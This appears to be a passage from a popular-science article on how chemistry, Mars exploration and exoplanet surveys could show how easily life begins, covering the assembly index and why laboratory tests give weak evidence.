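The second origin would have to be independent of ours. Meteorites have carried rock between Mars and Earth, so Martian microbes that shared our genetic code might be our relatives. If so, they would add little to what we know. Finding life with a separate origin on Earth would be just as useful as finding it on Mars.

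Finding that Mars had always been lifeless would be weaker evidence. By the rule of three, half a billion years of suitable conditions without life would rule out only rates above about 6 per billion years. Surveys of planets around other stars could eventually provide far more trials. Mills and colleagues note that if life starts easily but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, astronomers should find many atmospheres like that of the early Earth and few rich in oxygen.

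### What chemistry could show

Chemists can't find out how likely life is to start just by mixing likely ingredients and waiting. Earth's oceans hold about 10²¹ litres, so in 100 million years they provide about 10²⁹ litre-years of chemistry. If life starts once per 10²⁸ litre-years on average, it should have started about ten times on Earth in that time. At the same rate, a laboratory that kept a million litres going for a century would have one chance in 10²⁰ of seeing it happen, so a failed experiment would be almost no evidence that life is rare.

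Measuring each stage separately, as engineers do with the parts of a reactor, would be more useful. Chemists could measure how often random RNA chains help to copy other chains, how long those chains last in warm or frozen water, and whether natural cycles of wetting and drying make them longer. They would also need to test whether the products of one stage can survive the conditions required for the next. A rate calculated from these measurements would replace much of the guesswork in the prior.

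Walker warns that when chemists aim to make the molecules of modern life, their own choices may help produce the result. They choose pure ingredients, add them in a helpful order and remove unwanted products, none of which happens in a natural pool. She recommends recording these choices in a standard form and measuring how complex the products are, whether or not they resemble known life. One measure, the assembly index, is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build a molecule. In tests on a range of samples, only those made by living things contained molecules with an index above about 15. An experiment that passed that level without using anything made by organisms would show that chemistry can produce such complexity before life exists.

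A tested mechanism would also show what conditions life needs to begin, such as dry land, certain minerals or a certain temperature range. Astronomers could then look for planets with those conditions and start to estimate how common they are, which the 13 to 1 odds do not establish.
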